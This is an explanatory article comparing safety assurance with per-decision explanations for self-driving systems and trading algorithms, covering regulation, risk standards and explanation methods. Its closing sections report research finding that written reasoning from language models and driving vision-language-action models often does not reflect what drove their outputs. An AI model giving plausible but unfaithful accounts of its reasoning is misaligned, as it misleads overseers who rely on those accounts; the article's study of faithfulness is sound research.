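# Showing that a self-driving system or trading algorithm is safe as a whole, compared with explaining its single decisions

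## What driving systems and trading algorithms decide, and two questions to ask of them

Automated driving systems and trading algorithms act at high speed without a person approving each action. A driving system steers and brakes a car, and a trading algorithm sends buy and sell orders to a financial market. People who are responsible for such a system, or affected by it, can ask for two things. The first is whole-system safety assurance, which is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that the system will behave acceptably across all the conditions of its intended use. The second is a per-decision explanation, which gives the reason the system produced a particular output in a particular situation. Regulators of both industries mostly ask for assurance and seldom ask for the reason behind each turn of the wheel or each order.

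### How a driving system works

Regulators call the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". The UN defines it as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This includes braking and changing lanes but not choosing a destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform this entire task on a sustained basis, within stated conditions, according to FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a whole journey, but it counts as driver assistance because a person has to watch the road and stays responsible.

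The roads, speeds, weather and other stated conditions for which engineers designed the system make up its operational design domain (ODD). DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, collected standard definitions that also mention time of day and whether certain traffic or road features are present. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

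In the classical design, which engineers call modular, separate programs do the work in sequence. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, and Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe much the same chain:

1. Sensing: cameras record colour and texture, lidar (ranging by laser) measures distance and shape, and radar measures speed, even in bad weather.
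2. Perception: software turns these readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity.
3. Prediction: the system forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds.
4. Planning: it computes a path and a speed for the car.
5. Control: it converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Suppose a car with such a system is travelling at 50 km/h down a dry city street when a white plastic bag blows across its lane. The perception module draws a box around the bag and labels it an unknown object. The prediction module extends the box's path into the lane, the planning module finds no clear way round, and the car brakes hard. Nobody is hurt, though the driver behind has to brake as well. Kapse points out that perception modules typically pass on only a box and a label, leaving out the surrounding scene, which later modules could have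 used. Here, the lost detail might be the bag's fluttering. An early error passes to the later modules, each of which can work correctly on a wrong input.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single model that turns sensor readings directly into driving commands or a planned path. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. The model first learns to imitate human drivers, and then engineers refine it on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, using a score that rewards safe outcomes. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 and discarded thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Such a system may have no line of code that tells the car to brake for unknown objects, because the model's numerical weights produce that behaviour.

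The term "end-to-end" covers a wide range of systems, however. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many influential end-to-end systems still compute intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space, and differ from modular ones mainly in that engineers train the parts together for the final driving plan. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, uses a mixture of the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and another that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the output of both to predict how other road users will move and generate trajectories for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then checks every proposed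 trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and serves as a backstop if one risks a collision. Waymo has a commercial interest in this comparison. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president criticises competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems.

Whatever the design, the system repeats its calculation many times a second. Nebot and Berrio Perez put Tesla's rate at 36 cycles a second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds. At 50 km/h the car moves about 40 centimetres between cycles. Two seconds of hard braking therefore contain about 70 successive outputs, which people together call "the decision to brake".

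An ADS also needs a procedure for when it cannot continue, for instance because a sensor has failed or the road ahead is outside its ODD. Systems at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale first ask a person in the car to take over. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it requires the car to carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a "minimum risk condition" if that person does not respond. This usually means a standstill in as safe a place as the car can reach. Guidance to the new UN regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition". Level 4 systems must reach this condition without a person's help.

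Most of the people who bear the consequences are outside the company, and many are not in the car. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, with a separate entry for pedestrians with reduced mobility. It also lists the investigators and insurers who deal with accidents.

### How a trading algorithm works

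Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, interprets this definition broadly. If a computer chooses the price, the trading counts as algorithmic even when a trader clicks to approve each order. Using a program only to alert a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade. According to ESMA, professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

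The process usually starts with a signal, a number computed from data to help decide whether to trade. It may be a forecast of tomorrow's price, or the gap between a fund's holdings and its target. Order generation turns the signal into an instruction, such as to sell a certain number of a company's shares by a certain time. In many firms a human portfolio manager gives that instruction, and the algorithm takes over only at the next stage.

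That stage exists because large orders move prices. A seller who offers a large block at once uses up the available buyers and has to accept worse and worse prices. Traders therefore divide the original instruction, the parent order, into many small child orders. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, define a parent order by its stock, its direction (buy or sell), its start and end times and its total quantity *Q*. The simplest method of slicing trades equal amounts at regular intervals. With *K* trading times in the window, each child order has the size

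*Q* / *K*.

In one example, a sale of 6,000 shares between 10:30 and 11:00 is split into thirty orders of 200 shares, one a minute. Traders call this method TWAP, for time-weighted average price. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes other common methods, such as following the historical pattern of trading volume through the day or keeping to a constant share of the volume as it occurs.

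Execution also involves choosing a price. An aggressive sell order trades at once at the best price any buyer is offering. A passive one is placed at the lowest price sellers are asking, so it earns more if a buyer comes but may never trade. Shen and colleagues let language models raise or lower the quantity traded each minute by up to half. In a simulation using aggressive orders and Shenzhen market data from April 2026, the better of two models beat equal slicing by about one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) of the price.

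The best data on scale come from *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020), which uses the records of four algorithms that a large broker ran for 961 institutions between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order sought to trade $287,000 over 84 minutes. Some 2.3 million parent orders produced over 300 million child orders, which is about 130 each, or one every forty seconds or so. Together, the four algorithms sent roughly ten child orders per second of market hours. These figures are old and describe patient investors. Market makers, firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell, revise their quotes much more often. Larger parent orders also take longer. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that typical times on the Tokyo Stock Exchange range from about 200 seconds for very small parent orders to 90 minutes for very large ones.

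A trade affects more people than its buyer and seller. Beason and Wahal found that prices moved by about two basis points on average within ten seconds of an aggressive child order, and that passive orders moved them by almost one, whether or not those orders later traded. The investors whose money institutions manage bear the resulting costs. Erroneous orders can do wider damage, and ESMA treats them as a risk to market stability as well as to the firm.

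Suppose an algorithm sells 10,000 shares of one company in fifty child orders of 200 shares each, on an afternoon with no news and little price movement. A forecast may have fallen below a threshold. A portfolio manager may have wanted cash and left the algorithm to choose only the timing and price of each order. Or a software fault may have produced the orders. Other traders would see the same sales in all three cases.

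### One event, or all conditions of use

"Why did it do that?" is a question about one event. For the car, the answer is in the sensor readings and calculations from the few seconds before it braked. For the sale, it is in the signal or instruction behind the parent order and the market data at the time of each child order. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish several forms of the question, including why the system did X, why it did not do Y, and what it would do if Z. A passenger, for example, may want to know why the car did not drive over the bag.

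"Is the system that did it safe?" is a question about how the system behaves across all its conditions of use. For the car, these are all the roads, weather and traffic within its ODD, and the answer has to cover both how often the system brakes unnecessarily and how often it fails to brake when it should. It also has to cover situations the car has not yet met, and Nebot and Berrio Perez call the range of possible driving situations effectively unbounded. Trading has no term as settled as the ODD, but ESMA notes that an algorithm may be tied to particular instruments, trading venues or strategies. Within those bounds, the safety question covers market crashes and data failures as well as normal trading. How much risk is acceptable is a matter for a separate standard.

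People often run together three possible answers to these questions. A per-decision explanation, also called a local explanation, answers the first. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, across its inputs. Safety assurance answers the second. For the two examples they might look like this:

| | The car and the plastic bag | The sale of 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision explanation | The system labelled the bag an unknown object and predicted that it would cross the car's path within two seconds. | At 14:05 the forecast for this share fell below the selling threshold. |
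| Global explanation | The system brakes for any unidentified object above a certain size in its lane. | The algorithm sells whenever its forecast falls below the threshold, and spreads each sale evenly over time. |
| Safety assurance | Evidence and argument that across the whole ODD the system brakes when it must and seldom brakes without need. | Evidence and argument that in calm and turbulent markets alike the algorithm's orders stay within set limits and do not disrupt trading. |

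A global explanation describes a system as a whole, and the description can be accurate even if the system is dangerous. Global explanations are the easiest kind to mistake for assurance, because assurance is also about the whole system.

*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guide from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, lists five things that may need explaining: the learning algorithm that produced the model, the global logic of the model, the logic of the system as a whole, local decisions, and how parameters and internal structures relate to concepts people understand. The distinction between model and system matters for a car like Waymo's. If the separate checking layer rejects a trajectory and the car brakes as a result, a perfect account of the model that proposed the trajectory will not explain the braking. Similarly, an account of a trading system's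 forecasting model would leave out how the system slices orders.

Different people want different items from this list. According to Ward, developers mainly need global explanations, to improve a design and foresee its failures, though they may need local ones for unusual cases. Users and accident investigators want to understand individual decisions. Ward also describes interpretability, which lets people understand a model, as one way to provide assurance. An explanation can therefore serve as evidence of safety, alongside test results and operating records.

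Firms are responsible for showing that their systems are safe. Under the UN regulation, UN News (2026) reports, manufacturers must "demonstrate that their ADS [automated driving system] poses no unreasonable risk". They do this largely through a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. Firms trading in the EU must already test their algorithms to avoid contributing to disorderly markets.

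## How safe a system must be, and compared with what

Every moving car carries some risk, so nobody can show that one is completely safe. Evidence can support a safety claim only if the claim specifies the system (including its software version), the conditions in which it will run, which harms count, and how much harm is acceptable. For a robotaxi, the claim might be that one release of the software will injure no more than a stated number of people per million kilometres on the mapped streets of one city.

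Engineers usually express harm as risk, which is probability times severity, summed over the situations the system may meet:

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that situation *i* leads to harm over a given distance, and *s*ᵢ is how bad that harm is. Suppose that in a million kilometres, the car that brakes for plastic bags causes an average of 0.05 minor injuries by braking needlessly, as cars behind run into it, and 0.002 serious injuries by failing to brake for pedestrians. If one serious injury counts as much as 50 minor ones, needless braking contributes 0.05 to the risk and missed pedestrians contribute 0.1, for a total of 0.15. If engineers made the car less likely to brake for objects it cannot identify, the ride would be smoother and minor injuries might fall to 0.02, but serious ones might rise to 0.003. The total risk would then be higher, at 0.17.

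The weight of 50 is a value judgement, and a different weight could reverse the result. The acceptable level of *R* is also a value judgement, and the rival standards for driving differ mainly in how they set that level and in whether they depend only on the sum or also on who bears it.

### Unreasonable risk

UN, EU and US rules all use the phrase "unreasonable risk", meaning risk above the level that society accepts for the activity. This standard allows for some crashes but does not specify how many are too many, or who decides. The UN rules require the manufacturer to show that the risk remaining after all its precautions is not unreasonable. The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft of these rules set no quantitative performance requirements but contained general ones, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

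In the United States, the phrase "unreasonable risk" is older than automated driving. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, reminded the federal road-safety regulator that the phrase is already part of the legal definition of motor vehicle safety. The regulator mostly decides which risks are unreasonable after vehicles are on the road, when it investigates defects and breaches of its standards.

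The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text, calls risk unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in similar transport services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). The Commission last amended the regulation in March 2026. Under the original definition, a driverless shuttle bus should therefore be compared with a bus that has a driver, not with a private car.

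A footnote in the 2022 text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 20 hours a day, would take 500 days to drive ten million hours, so it could have one death about every sixteen months and still meet the criterion. The criterion is not binding. Manufacturers set their own, taking into account accident data, the state of the technology and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", where such data exist.

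### The careful and competent driver

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft UN regulation required an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the regulation on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force.

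The imagined careful and competent driver is better than the average one. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, explains that average drivers include competent people who are not always careful, and people who are distracted or drunk. The difference matters because crash statistics cover all drivers, and no country keeps separate figures for careful and competent ones.

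Manufacturers therefore need some other way to apply the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance on the UN rules would allow at least two approaches, without favouring either. In the first, the manufacturer compares the ADS with a reference driver. It might simulate a driver with a fixed reaction time and braking strength, run that driver through thousands of scenarios in which another car cuts in, and check that the ADS avoids every collision the simulated driver avoids. In the second, the manufacturer checks how the car behaves, such as whether it keeps its distance, slows in fog and gives cyclists room. The manufacturer would have to explain its choice and take account of differences between countries.

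Authorities that prefer the behavioural approach have borrowed from driving tests. *Automated vehicles* describes a method that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering for automated lane-keeping systems. The method's model driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. British officials have adapted the framework that their own examiners use.

The standard's obvious weakness is its vagueness. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison in general but considers it insufficient without objective criteria, because manufacturers need to know what they are certifying and regulators need something to check. Others think the standard is too low. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for traditional ones, and only 3% wanted looser standards.

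Britain had a long argument about this. Its two Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, and the Commissions left the choice of standard to the government. When the government later proposed a "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

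The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. Vehicles could meet either aim without meeting the other. If they were a little safer than the average driver, they could improve road safety and still be less safe than a careful and competent one. Even vehicles that matched a careful and competent driver could make the roads more dangerous if cheap rides led to far more traffic.

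The section of the Act with these aims was not yet in force in August 2026. Under the department's draft statement, automated vehicles would have to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined a measurable one, and because going beyond the UN rules could delay vehicles that would prevent injuries. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

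The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British deployments will be too small to show statistically whether a fleet meets such a target. Risk varies between types of road, and police collision records are unreliable in some regions. Collision figures also arrive too late, since the government has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before the vehicle has a record. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about observable behaviour. Explainability is not among them, because the department thinks other parts of the regulatory system should deal with it.

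### Positive risk balance, and who bears the risk

In Germany, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert group appointed by the transport minister, held that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles*, a 2017 summary of the commission's rules, makes the stronger claim that automated driving is "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents. If "human driving" means actual driving, including by drunk and tired people, the commission's test is easier to meet than the standard of a careful and competent driver.

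The commission also said that in an unavoidable accident, a system must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. EU law has a similar ban, and adds that a vehicle must not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of those outside. These rules apply to emergencies, so a fleet can obey them every time and still, over a year, shift injuries from one group of road users to another, for instance because its sensors recognise cars more reliably than bicycles.

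*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, starts with something close to a positive risk balance. Automated vehicles should reduce physical harm, or at least not increase it, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. The report adds that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers, should end up at greater risk than under that benchmark, and that existing inequalities should be reduced. A car might have to leave more space around cyclists or drive more slowly near them to give them the same protection as other road users. These recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

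Britain has moved towards a weaker version of the condition. PACTS (2024), a road-safety advisory body, reported that the government planned a fairness principle to ensure that automated vehicles do "not adversely impact vulnerable road users". Under the 2026 draft, vehicles are to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording may allow some increase, and the draft does not specify how much would be disproportionate.

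### A fleet that protects passengers and injures cyclists

Suppose that human drivers, over a set of journeys, injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists, and that an automated fleet making the same journeys injures 40 occupants and 24 cyclists. Suppose also that these numbers reflect real differences in risk and not chance. Total injuries fall by 36%, from 100 to 64, while injuries to cyclists rise by 20%.

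| Standard | Does the fleet meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes | The fleet injures 36 fewer people. |
| No unreasonable risk, as the EU defined it in 2022 | Probably | The definition refers to the overall risk to occupants and other road users. |
| Careful and competent driver | Unknown | The 100 injuries are the work of all human drivers, including careless ones. |
| Better road safety in Great Britain | Yes, if traffic does not grow too much | At 60% more journeys, the fleet would injure about 102 people. |
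| No disproportionate increase for any group | Open to dispute | The British draft gives no threshold. |
| No group at greater risk | No | Injuries to cyclists rise from 20 to 24. |

Comparing the fleet with careful and competent drivers gives the least certain result. If such drivers would injure 50 occupants and 12 cyclists on these journeys, 62 people in total, the fleet would narrowly fail. If they would injure 60 occupants and 15 cyclists, the fleet would pass on the total but would still injure nine more cyclists than they would. A behavioural assessment could pass or fail the fleet, depending on whether the examiners happened to see what the cars do wrong around bicycles.

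Counting injuries also treats them all as equally severe, and a cyclist has no metal shell or airbag. Let one cyclist's injury count as much as *w* occupants' injuries. Human drivers then cause harm of 80 + 20*w*, and the fleet causes 40 + 24*w*. The fleet does better as long as

40 + 24*w* < 80 + 20*w*,

which means *w* < 10. The fleet's advantage therefore survives quite a large difference in severity, though not an unlimited one.

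The argument for judging a fleet by its total injuries is that every injured person counts equally. Keeping the fleet off the road would spare four cyclists but leave 40 more occupants injured, and it is hard to explain to those 40 why their injuries matter less. Many people both cycle and travel by car, and someone who does not know which they will do next may well prefer the fleet. Strictly protecting every group can also have perverse results, such as ruling out a fleet that injured only five occupants but 21 cyclists. And each extra group for which a manufacturer has to prove safety leaves less data per group.

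However, the people who gain are mostly not the people who lose. Occupants choose the ride and benefit from it. A cyclist who never uses a robotaxi faces more danger, gets nothing in return, and has not agreed to the exchange. Cyclists may also be at higher risk to begin with. If the journeys involved 10,000 occupants and 1,000 cyclists, human drivers would injure 0.8% of the occupants and 2% of the cyclists, making a cyclist's risk two and a half times an occupant's. With the automated fleet, the figures would be 0.4% and 2.4%, making a cyclist's risk six times an occupant's.

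The total can also hide a fault that engineers could repair. Rather than ban the fleet or accept it as it is, regulators could require it to pass cyclists more slowly, or keep it off streets with heavy bicycle traffic until the manufacturer finds the cause. If slower passing brought the injuries to 42 occupants and 19 cyclists, the total would fall to 61 and no group would be worse off than with human drivers. When such a remedy is available, the 36% improvement is a weak argument for accepting the extra harm to cyclists. The argument is stronger if manufacturers have tried the remedies and a small increase remains. A rule against "disproportionate" increases allows that judgement, but regulators would have to say in advance how large an increase they will tolerate, or manufacturers will argue that their own is proportionate.

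### What "safe" means in trading, and for whom

Nearly everyone on a road wants to avoid a crash. Traders have no such common interest, since a higher price is good for the seller and bad for the buyer. Losing money on a trade does not make an algorithm unsafe, because losing on some trades is a normal part of the business. What "safe" means in trading therefore depends on whom the rules protect.

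To a firm's owners and creditors, an algorithm is safe if it cannot lose enough money to make the firm insolvent. Other traders need an orderly market, where faults do not make prices jump and algorithms do not flood trading venues with messages. Investors also need protection from abuse such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand.

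An algorithm can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. If a fund's algorithm responds to a falling price by selling a very large holding within a minute, it may save the fund from a bigger loss but push the price far below where it would otherwise have settled, hurting everyone else who has to sell that afternoon. A spoofing algorithm can make steady profits and stay well within its loss limits while deceiving other traders. A firm can ruin itself by mistakenly selling at bad prices to willing buyers, while the rest of the market carries on almost as usual.

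EU trading law mainly protects the market. Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls against sending erroneous orders and contributing to a disorderly market, even if they would profit from the disorder. Firms must also make sure that nobody can use their systems for market abuse.

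US guidance for banks focuses on harm to the bank itself. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued with two other banking regulators in April 2026, defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Its examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and poor financial or risk-management decisions. A trading model that disturbed prices without costing the bank anything would fit the definition poorly, though the disturbance might be illegal. The guidance is not enforceable.

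This difference is more between two kinds of rule than between the United States and the EU. The United States also has separate rules on market access and manipulation, and the EU also supervises the solvency of its banks. A firm can satisfy one kind of rule without satisfying the other, so a claim that a trading algorithm is "safe" means little until the firm says who it is safe for.

Neither kind of rule compares the algorithm with a careful and competent human trader. Nobody has agreed on a standard for such a trader, and there are good reasons for this. Drivers all have roughly the same task, and a driving test and a highway code describe how to do it well, but traders have different and often opposed tasks. A careful pension fund spreads its purchases over days, while a careful market maker may change its prices many times a second and withdraw some of them when the market turns, so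 no single style of trading could be taught to both.

Trading algorithms also lack a human comparison group. Millions of people still drive on the streets that robotaxis use, so researchers can compare the two on similar journeys. In professional markets, few people still trade without algorithms, and those who do tend to handle different trades. Records from the years when people did most of the trading are of limited use, because those people traded mostly against one another, in markets that have since changed.

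Harm is also harder to count in trading than in driving. Police and insurers can usually agree that a collision took place. A sudden fall in a share price may be disorder or the market's correct response to bad news, and it often takes an investigation to tell which. A trading algorithm's orders also change the prices used to judge it, so working out how a human trader would have done in its place would require knowing how every other trader would have reacted to the human's orders.

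Firms have benchmarks for trading costs. They can compare the price an algorithm obtained with the average price over the same period, or with the price it would have obtained by splitting the order into equal parts over time. These comparisons show how well the algorithm traded for its client, but not whether it could bankrupt the firm or disrupt the market on an unusual day. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions comparing one model with another, and leaves each bank to set its own thresholds for acceptable performance. Because trading algorithms have no human standard to meet, firms and regulators rely more on fixed limits, such as the largest order an algorithm may send or the most it may lose in a day.

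## What an explanation of one decision is, and which laws require one

Engineers can explain a single decision in several ways. They can estimate how much each input contributed to the output, look for a change to the input that would have changed the output, or mark the parts of a camera image that influenced it. Some recent driving models also generate a reason in words. Each method explains the decision in a slightly different sense, and any of them can produce an explanation that is easy to understand but wrong about what produced the output.

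### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input to a model a share of the credit for one output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a fair way for partners to divide what they earn together. Here the inputs take the place of the partners, and the output takes the place of the earnings. The credit of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is

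φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values, such as their averages. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The result is the average change in output from adding *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

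Suppose an algorithm uses two signals: momentum, meaning that the share price has been rising, and low volatility, meaning that it has been steady. With neither signal it orders no shares. It orders 400 on momentum alone, 100 on low volatility alone, and 1,000 on both. There are two possible orders of adding the signals:

| Signal that comes first | Momentum adds | Low volatility adds |
|---|---|---|
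| Momentum | 400 | 600 |
| Low volatility | 900 | 100 |
| Average | 650 | 350 |

Momentum therefore gets credit for 650 shares and low volatility for 350. These add up to 1,000 because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

These numbers are of some use to a supervisor, such as a compliance officer at the firm or an official at a regulator. The supervisor can see that both signals pushed towards buying and that momentum mattered more. If the firm had said the algorithm ignores momentum, the 650 would disprove that.

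However, without the momentum signal the algorithm would have bought only 100 shares, not the 350 credited to low volatility. It buys 500 of the 1,000 shares only when both signals are present, and the method splits those 500 equally between the signals. Different algorithms can also produce the same credits. Suppose two other algorithms each buy 1,000 shares when both signals are present. If one buys 650 on momentum alone and 350 on low volatility alone, and the other buys 300 on momentum alone and none on low volatility alone, the credits are the same for both.

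The credits also depend on the baseline. If the supervisor compares the order with one from a day when momentum was already strong but the price was volatile, the baseline order is 400 shares. Low volatility then gets credit for all 600 extra shares, and momentum gets none. Both calculations are correct, so a supervisor needs to know which baseline the firm used. Neither shows whether 1,000 shares was too large an order for the market that day.

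Exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model. Some combinations may be impossible in practice, such as a price that has risen sharply over the past hour and an hourly average that has not moved. The model still produces an output for them, and that output affects the credits.

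### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. Engineers usually look for the smallest such change. If *f* is the model, *x* the actual input and *y*′ the output that someone would have preferred or expected, they search for the input *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′.

Here *d* is the distance between the two inputs. Someone has to decide how to measure it, for instance whether a small fall in momentum counts as a bigger change than a large rise in volatility.

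A single output can have several true counterfactuals. If a supervisor asks why the order was for more than 500 shares, the firm can answer that it would have been for 100 without the momentum signal, or for 400 without low volatility. The firm may prefer the answer that makes it look more careful.

Counterfactuals are easy to check, because engineers can rerun the model with the changed input. For the car that brakes for a plastic bag, they could replay the recorded sensor data, change the label from "unknown object" to "plastic bag", and see whether the planning module still finds no way through. They would have to rerun the whole system, including any separate checking layer.

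### Saliency maps

A camera image can have millions of pixels, and the credit of any one of them means little to a person. A saliency map shows the influence of all of them at once, as a heat map laid over the image. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel *xⱼ*, how strongly the output *f* responds to a tiny change in its brightness:

*sⱼ* = | ∂*f* / ∂*xⱼ* |

If *f* is braking strength, the bright areas on the map are where a small change would most affect braking. Another version covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

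In the plastic bag example, the map would probably be brightest around the bag. That would rule out some explanations, such as a reaction to a traffic light. But it would not show why that area influenced the decision, because the map would look much the same whether the model had mistaken the bag for a dog, treated it as an unknown object, or reacted to its shadow.

Some maps show even less. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before, often a neat outline of the object. Such a map cannot be showing what the network learned, because replacing the weights had erased it.

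### Reasons in words

Several driving models of 2025 and 2026 generate text about the scene before they generate a path for the car. Engineers call them vision-language-action models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of the leading ones, which connect the text to the path in different ways:

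- Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, both from the chipmaker Nvidia, write one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A separate component then produces the path, using the language model's output.
- AutoVLA writes a longer chain of reasoning and continues with a series of symbols that encode the car's movements.
- ORION answers a series of questions about the scene. Its planner works from an internal numerical summary and does not read the text itself.

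A passenger or a judge can read the sentence about the truck without technical training, but it is harder to establish whether the truck is really why the car moved right. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving. The survey warns that a faster model may keep the better driving that comes from training on such reasoning, but lose the faithfulness of its explanations to its decisions.

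### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is a poor test of faithfulness, because a person who reads "stopped truck" and sees a truck will usually be satisfied, whether or not the truck caused the output. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the explanation to see whether the output changes accordingly, or by changing the input to see whether the explanation does.

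Researchers developed many of these tests on ordinary language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, to see whether the final answer changed. Other researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions using it. One such study found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions instead of planting hints. For example, a model might give the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justify it differently each time. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were not entirely faithful.

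Manalu and colleagues applied both kinds of intervention to driving. They changed the meaning of the text each model had written about a scene by rewriting the decision, negating it or swapping in one from another scene. They then fed the new text back to the model and measured how far, on average, the path moved from the original. Any change of wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the model's cameras. They used 799 scenes from one driving dataset and 349 from another.

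They also compared the unedited text with the unedited path. If the text mentioned moving left, did the path end up on the left?

| Model | Largest effect of changing the meaning (blank cameras = 100%) | Effect of deleting the text | Stated direction matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| AutoVLA (349-scene collection) | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
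| ORION | 4% | 7% | Too few scenes |

Alpamayo-1.5 drove almost the same path without any reasoning, but text with the wrong meaning could push it off that path. The 19% effect may look small because it is measured against blanking the cameras, which is a drastic change. In absolute terms, the rewritten decision moved the end of the path about two metres more than a paraphrase did.

AutoVLA has the opposite problem. Its text usually matches the car's path, but changing the text's meaning affects the path less than deleting the text does. The two probably match because both draw on the same images and driving instructions. A person reading the text would get a fairly good description of what the car is about to do, but a much less reliable account of why.

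For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the path's direction about as well as a coin toss would. This result may exaggerate the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right, so "left" would be counted as wrong.

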